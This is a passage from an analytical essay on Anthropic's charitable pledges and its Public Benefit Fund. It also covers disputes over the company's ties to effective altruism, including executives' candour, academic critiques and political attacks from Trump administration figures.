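Anthropic probably means the compounding version, because the other eventually gives absurd results. When the price rises from 20 to 20.5 times the baseline, shareholders gain 2.5%, and the Fund would take nearly all of that gain. At 25 times the baseline, the Fund would be due 101% of the company. A board with discretion would stop long before that, but it is hard to believe that the lawyers intended such a formula.

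The board's discretion matters more than the arithmetic, because the board *may* add 2% but doesn't have to, so the guaranteed increase is zero on either reading. The first test of that discretion will come soon, since on 4 December Fortune put the shares at around $120, about 45% above the offer price and only a few dollars below the first step. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the Fund's governance and milestones in the coming months, and it would be better to have those rules before the board makes its first decision.

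### How much might reach charities?

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will be dedicated to the public good, counting the founders' pledge, the employees' programme and the Fund (ABC News, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). The published figures add up to about 18%, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The table combines them, using share numbers for the employees' programme calculated from TechCrunch's estimates.

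| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $120 | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 million | $112 billion | $162 billion | The founders can withdraw it |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion | Set aside, but Anthropic owns the Fund |
| Company's match | about 560 million | $46 billion | $67 billion | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | $29 billion | Irrevocable once an employee transfers the shares |

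The largest promise is also the least binding. TechCrunch sensibly left it out of its widely repeated total of $156 billion, which counts the other three promises and values shares at about $95 each. Only the employees' part and its match, about a quarter of the total in the table, are on course to leave the control of Anthropic and its founders without a further decision by either.

Anthropic's gifts have been much smaller so far. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. Like some of OpenAI's giving, that programme may win customers. Anthropic has also promised $50 million for local nonprofits to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, whose head led the 2025 petition against OpenAI's restructuring. The gift came more than a year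 after the petition, so it cannot have influenced it, but one of the best-known critics of OpenAI's charitable record now stands to receive money from OpenAI's main rival. If Anthropic fails to fulfil its own charitable promises, people may wonder whether the foundation would be as quick to complain.

### What recipients and critics expect

Charities are preparing for a large increase in donations without counting on it. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment so that it can supply many more phones. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work later. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that it might grow a lot but did not expect to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Peter Singer called the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity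 to reduce extreme poverty.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has calculated that the valuations of leading American AI firms imply at least $37 billion a year of additional intended giving. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so this would be an increase of about 6%. That is large but would not transform charities in general, though it would transform the causes that effective altruists favour. If the $250 billion in promises at Anthropic were all real and paid out at 5% a year, they would produce $12.5 billion annually, more than the $8 billion that, by Pollard's account, Coefficient Giving has directed in total since 2014.

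Small fields may not be able to use so much money. In AI safety, where qualified people are scarce, a large increase in funding could draw in weak projects or bid up salaries without producing more good research. Kumar Garg, who works at Renaissance Philanthropy matching donors with scientific projects, warns that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Global health can absorb far more, especially through cash transfers, though the cost of saving a life would rise as donors used up the cheapest opportunities.

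Olson (2026) forecasts in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. OpenAI's foundation may already be one on paper. Anthropic's Fund does not fit the description, because it is not a charity and has announced no timetable for giving anything away.

Critics also doubt the motive. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, places the Fund in the context of the public's growing hostility to AI. The timing supports their suspicion, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an obvious interest in looking generous. For those who might receive the money, the motive matters less than the fact that Anthropic has named no recipients and can choose them later. Until it does, anyone hoping to be chosen has a reason to avoid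 criticising the company.

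## Effective altruism as a label: reputation, distance and attack

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have pledged most of their wealth to charity, but neither accepts the label "effective altruist". Some members of the movement think the Amodeis are hiding old ties to it, while officials in Washington apply the label to the company as an insult. The dispute is confusing because "effective altruist" can refer to what people call themselves, what they believe, or whom they live and work with.

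### Identity, belief and networks

People identify with the movement if they call themselves effective altruists. They hold its views if, for example, they compare causes by how much good a dollar does and count a stranger's wellbeing as much as a neighbour's. They belong to its networks if they take its grants, work for its organisations or share a house with its members.

A person can be connected to effective altruism in one way and not in others. A donor who follows GiveWell's advice may never have heard of effective altruism. An accountant at one of the movement's charities belongs to its networks but may think its philosophy is nonsense.

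The label, the beliefs and the networks also need different kinds of evidence. Someone who says "I don't identify as an effective altruist" is the best authority on that, at least about the present. What people write and give to is evidence of their beliefs, and records of jobs, grants and addresses are evidence of their networks. A person can therefore truthfully reject the label and still hold the beliefs or belong to the networks.

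### From asset to liability

Until late 2022 the effective altruism label was useful to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety. According to estimates in Hao's *Gods and Demons*, funding for the safety research that the movement backed exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. At the start of 2022 Bankman-Fried announced a fund that would give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, by the end of the year. Young labs could also find staff in the movement who already worried about AI.

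Even then, some people avoided the name. In *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, an EA Forum discussion, one contributor recalls an older norm of treating effective altruism as a question rather than an identity.

Hao writes that after FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruism went out of fashion in the technology industry as quickly as it had come in, and many people dropped the label. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had begun largely as a joke at the movement's expense, but it then became a serious campaign for faster AI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, many people in the industry blamed effective altruism. The evidence for that is poor, but the belief can damage the movement's reputation even if it is false.

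Dario Amodei's first well-known denial came in July 2023, after FTX's collapse but before the dismissal at OpenAI. In a podcast interview with *The New York Times*, he said he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". The dismissal therefore cannot explain why he began to distance himself from effective altruism, but FTX's collapse might, since Bankman-Fried had been Anthropic's largest investor.

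Nobody seems to have measured how much the effective altruism label now harms the people who use it. One forum member guessed that perhaps 20% of people in technology recognise the name, and another suspected that most of those who do have no strong opinion of it. A third thought recognition was higher among people who work on AI in Silicon Valley. Anthropic hires and raises money mainly in that small community, so the name could matter a good deal to the company even if most Americans have never heard it.

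Many people who still go to the movement's events now call themselves "EA adjacent". The contributors to *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* offer several explanations:

- They fear for their careers or their organisation's reputation.
- They feel that the movement's leaders let them down, over FTX or something else.
- They think outsiders will misunderstand. One contributor compares it to a liberal Episcopalian who hesitates to say "I'm a Christian" to someone who has only met Mormons.
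- They want to look impartial, much as a baseball expert makes a more credible forecast by not mentioning that they support the Yankees.
- They disagree with other members about AI. Many effective altruists still debate whether anyone should try to build very powerful AI, and people at Anthropic have already decided.

The last explanation fits Anthropic best. Its staff have chosen a side in the movement's most bitter argument, and some of the company's harshest critics are effective altruists. But people with an honest disagreement can usually say what it is. Dario Amodei came close to doing so in 2023, when he said he sympathised with much of the movement but had not joined it. His sister Daniela gave a vaguer answer two years later.

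### Was Anthropic candid?

When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism for a March 2025 article on Anthropic, she replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She added that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". In the same article, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps shape Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists there, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

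Within days, the pseudonymous EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) collected evidence that the connection was much closer than this. Its title borrows a phrase OpenAI's board had used about Altman. Most of the evidence concerns personal and professional ties. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, so he joined in its first year, and Askell was the 67th. The post also mentions Anthropic's early investors, its trustees and the house Amodei shared with Karnofsky. Several senior employees had worked for the movement's organisations.

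Commenters and journalists have since added evidence about what the Amodeis believed. The website for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding to Karnofsky said the couple were "both excited about effective altruism" and asked guests to give to charities that GiveWell recommended. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement to 2008. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell's blog, he debated whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, and later changed his mind. Shultz finds this reasoning repellent. It is a clear example of the movement's method, from the year before people began to use the name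 "effective altruism".

The table sorts this evidence by what it can show.

| | Identity | Views | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist | Weighed charities by the deaths they prevent in 2010; "very sympathetic" in 2023 | Early signatory of the pledge; once shared a house with Karnofsky and advised Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei | Said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term | "Excited about" effective altruism in 2017 | Married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 |
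| Amanda Askell | Did not say in the 2025 article | Wrote her doctoral thesis on how ethics should handle infinities, a topic close to longtermism | Early signatory of the pledge; formerly married to MacAskill |

Lorenzo Buonanno made the best defence in the thread. He argued that the two women were truthfully denying membership of a social community, and that much of the evidence was more than ten years old, from a time when the movement was very different. He gave the example of a Catholic who founds a company with money from Catholic investors and later loses their faith. Ten years later, the founder could honestly say that it is not a Catholic company, although some of its staff are Catholic. He also pointed out that the *Wired* article described the investors' links to the movement just before the quotations, so readers already knew of them.

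burner2 replied that a literally true answer can still mislead. Someone who knew nothing about Anthropic might think it was like Google, where you may occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Other members concentrated on the words "I'm not the expert", and found them hard to believe from a woman married to one of the movement's best-known figures. One objected that people are not experts on something just because their spouse is, which is fair, but the wedding website suggests that she knew the subject well in her own right.

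Some thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website against anyone. Others answered that hundreds of guests could read it, and that what an AI executive thinks of effective altruism is of public interest. The second view seems right when a company asks the public to trust its leaders' judgement, but it is a poor reason to look into the private lives of ordinary employees.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave probably the most useful description, calling the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought the quotations were misleading on their own and would not have made those remarks, but had some sympathy for anyone whose words a journalist had selected. Askell similarly said in January 2026 that her remark was true, that it came from a much longer and better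 explanation, and that she had no control over how much of it the magazine printed.

Some evidence counts against her remark that effective altruism is not a theme of the organisation. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) reports a former employee's memory of Anthropic asking him in a job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the offer depended on his answer. A company that discusses large donations with job candidates has made giving part of its culture. A culture of giving isn't the same as effective altruism, since many generous people have no interest in comparing charities, but few other technology companies have one.

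Daniela Amodei's statement about her own identity is credible. But she gave a misleading impression of how close she had been to the movement when she said she was not an expert and called the term "effective altruism" outdated. This was a small evasion in an interview, and one commenter reasonably objected that a single awkward answer doesn't establish a pattern. There is no public full transcript, which would help settle how evasive the two women were, or public staff survey, which would show how much of a theme effective altruism is at Anthropic.

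Several members of the movement worried more about what the answers implied than about the answers themselves. One argued that Anthropic had drawn staff and money from a community that others had built, and that people will stop providing such help if nobody acknowledges it. Buonanno replied that the movement had received plenty in return, because early investors had made a fortune and the company publishes a lot of safety research. Another member was surprised by the reaction, since he thought nearly all executives of large companies talk like this. He thought effective altruists wrongly expect their friends to resist the effects of money and power, and should have learned otherwise from FTX.

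### What scholars and reporters object to

Academic critics are more concerned with the movement's effect on AI research than with who uses the label. In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism with six other ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and longtermism. They trace the group back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence.

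Gebru and Torres use the methods of intellectual history, comparing texts and following the people who moved between the groups. This can show where ideas came from. To show that eugenic thinking still affects what an AI company does, they would need to find decisions that it explains better than money or rivalry does, which is much harder. Defenders of the movement can also reply that a belief may be true whatever its origins, and that people in the supposedly related groups want incompatible things, as Tallinn and Thiel did. Gebru and Torres's practical advice to build systems for well-defined tasks, so that engineers can test them properly, is sensible even for people who reject the history.

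In their 2024 article *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine the safety field's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. The close ties between funders, advisers and labs described in earlier sections support this claim, but most new fields recruit through friends and cite their own members. The more serious charge is that the community protects its beliefs from criticism. This could be tested by comparing how safety researchers and researchers in other young fields respond to outsiders who prove them wrong.

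Hao criticises the movement partly for its social life. She describes effective altruists in Silicon Valley who worked, lived and slept almost entirely with each other, and writes of growing allegations of sexual harassment and abuse. She also thinks the movement and its accelerationist enemies are "preaching from the same bible", because both treat artificial general intelligence as nearly inevitable and want people like themselves to control it. That describes the founders of AI companies well, but it fits poorly with the effective altruists who want governments to stop anyone building such systems. Her picture of a movement disciplined enough to ignore the present also omits the many members who give to global health.

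Roytburg and Miller are the only critics here with large-scale data. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a language model, to find the relevant papers among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then scored each paper by its mix of keywords and mapped co-authorship, excluding authors with only one paper. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics research, so the connection depends on a few researchers.

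The results show a less stark divide than the word "schism" suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used terms from both vocabularies, although one stray keyword is enough to put someone in that group. The method also sorts people by their vocabulary rather than their attitude to effective altruism.

Their data also can't settle the "distraction argument" against work on extinction risk. To show that such work diverts money, a critic would need evidence that donors would otherwise have paid for research on present harms. That looks unlikely for Open Philanthropy, whose main alternatives were causes such as malaria and animal welfare. The argument is stronger when applied to attention, because legislators and journalists have limited time, but co-authorship data can't measure attention either. Some safety researchers, in turn, complain that ethicists often ask for "justice"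 or "inclusivity" without saying what an engineer should change.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

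Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei called for a national standard in a published statement, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though his investment firm owns part of the company.

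In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei's concern was sincere. He is probably right, but a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also hurts its competitors, so sincerity doesn't refute the charge.

A rule that Anthropic supported and that burdened its rivals more than itself would be better evidence of regulatory capture. Sacks's complaint about state laws fits California's SB 53 poorly, because the law requires openness from leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and not from small start-ups. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was the only major lab to back it. If the law protected established companies, the others had the same reason to support it. Sacks could answer that Anthropic had the least to lose because it already published much of what the law required.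 Anthropic's campaign for stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China supports his case better, since those limits hold back some of its competitors, whatever their effect on national security.

Even if the case against Anthropic were proven, effective altruism's part in it would remain unclear. In November 2025 Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) explains in the *Fortune* article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that worry about catastrophic AI risk. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

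The funding exists, and readers of a think tank's report should know who paid for it. Sacks's claim that the money shaped public opinion has much weaker support. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that this gap is almost no evidence of donors' influence. A useful test would be whether opinion changed after the spending, or changed most among people who saw the campaigns. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the billionaires pay to spread. He also denied that hundreds of separate groups using similar language amount to a conspiracy, and thought that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it.

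Sacks and others have offered evidence about people as well as money. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary on reporting by Politico, cites two Open Philanthropy grants to the RAND Corporation in spring 2023, totalling $15.5 million. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. That September he became one of Anthropic's first trustees. In March 2026 Sacks added in a post that AI staff from the Biden administration had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, says the post had nearly 60 million views.

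These ties justify asking questions. It would be evidence of steering if RAND had recommended a rule that helped Anthropic and hidden the connection, or if an official had favoured the company before joining it. A list of grants and jobs can't show either. Supporters of the theory also have to explain why people the movement funded led the campaign to call Anthropic unsafe. They could say that the movement is divided, but a divided movement would be poorly suited to lobbying for one company.

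The weakest evidence came from the investor Gavin Baker. In August 2026 he said "multiple people I trust" had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Fortune, 2026). Baker didn't name them. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

### The name as an insult

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, used the label against Anthropic in February 2026 during a contract dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company wanted two exceptions to the military's use of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. His statement, which members of the EA Forum reproduced in *Department of War*, accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious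 rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism".

He offered no evidence that effective altruism had anything to do with the two exceptions. People with no interest in the movement also object to mass surveillance. One forum member pointed out that Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons only because it thought the technology was still too unreliable. Another wrote that they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. A third warned that effective altruists were alienating half of American politics, and that a stance that makes members feel good may do nothing for AI safety.

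By September, an outside political adviser to Trump had written a memo about effective altruism that circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the memo said the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named both Amodeis among the people who built its network, and called their family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot".

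The memo is right about some of the network. For example, Daniela Amodei's husband once ran a philanthropy that funds AI safety. But it puts Dario Amodei at the foundation of the movement, when he is on record as an early donor and adviser. It also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without connecting them to him.

According to the memo, effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". This is a distortion, but most effective altruists do think that a person's nationality has no bearing on how much their suffering matters, and they often give abroad because a dollar goes further there. Someone who thinks Americans should help other Americans first has a real disagreement with them, which would remain if every fact in the memo were correct. But that disagreement is about whom to help, and it has little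 to do with whether an AI model is safe to release.

Effective altruism also has critics outside the right. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety are false. The donor has invested in an AI company and, like many people on both sides of the argument, stands to gain or lose from regulation.

Distancing itself from effective altruism does not seem to have protected Anthropic from these attacks. Hegseth and the author of the memo used the label after both Amodeis had rejected it. Several forum members had predicted this, arguing that evasive answers make the connection look more sinister than a plain account would. A plain account would have given Hegseth the same material, but critics could not have accused Anthropic of concealment.

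### After the listing

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and his colleague Caroline Ellison. The timing suited critics of effective altruism. Scharpf (2026) argues in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that technology founders use promises of charity to excuse reckless ways of getting rich. Scharpf, who trained as a development economist, also objects that effective altruists take credit for her field's work. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement existed, and won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2019.

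She is right about who did the research. But a charity evaluator does nothing wrong by borrowing good evidence, and a founder who claims to have invented it should be corrected. To support her charge of moral laundering, she needs evidence that planning to give the money away led people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Bankman-Fried is a plausible case. For Anthropic, she cites only the warning to investors that its technology could be catastrophic. This shows that the company knows the danger, but not that it uses charity as an excuse for creating it. The excuse its leaders give is the participation argument.

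The philosopher Stock makes a subtler version of the point. She argues that people who judge actions by their consequences can often easily persuade themselves that what suits them also serves the general good. They might justify a mansion, for instance, on the grounds that it could attract rich donors to the cause. This is a weakness in effective altruists' reasoning, although people with other moral views are also good at excusing themselves. Effective altruists tend to put numbers on their decisions, and outsiders can check those numbers when they are published.

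Others object to the movement's self-confidence. Shultz thinks effective altruists believe they are cleverer than everyone else and so know best where their money should go. d'Ancona (2026) uses the word "cult" in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Adelstein had mocked that label a year earlier, saying he would like to see the cult that saves 50,000 lives a year. Saving lives doesn't rule out cultish behaviour, but "cult" normally implies that members cannot easily leave or disagree, and effective altruists often do both in public.

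The new money has also revived interest in the effective altruism label. In August 2026, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* accused the movement of asking Americans "to care less about america". It predicted that well over $100 billion of AI wealth would make a few allied organisations very powerful, and named Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. *The Economist* put effective altruism on its cover that October. Outsiders will be able to test part of the prediction because Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants. Donations from Anthropic's employees will be harder to trace, because people who give through donor-advised funds can keep their names off the grants.
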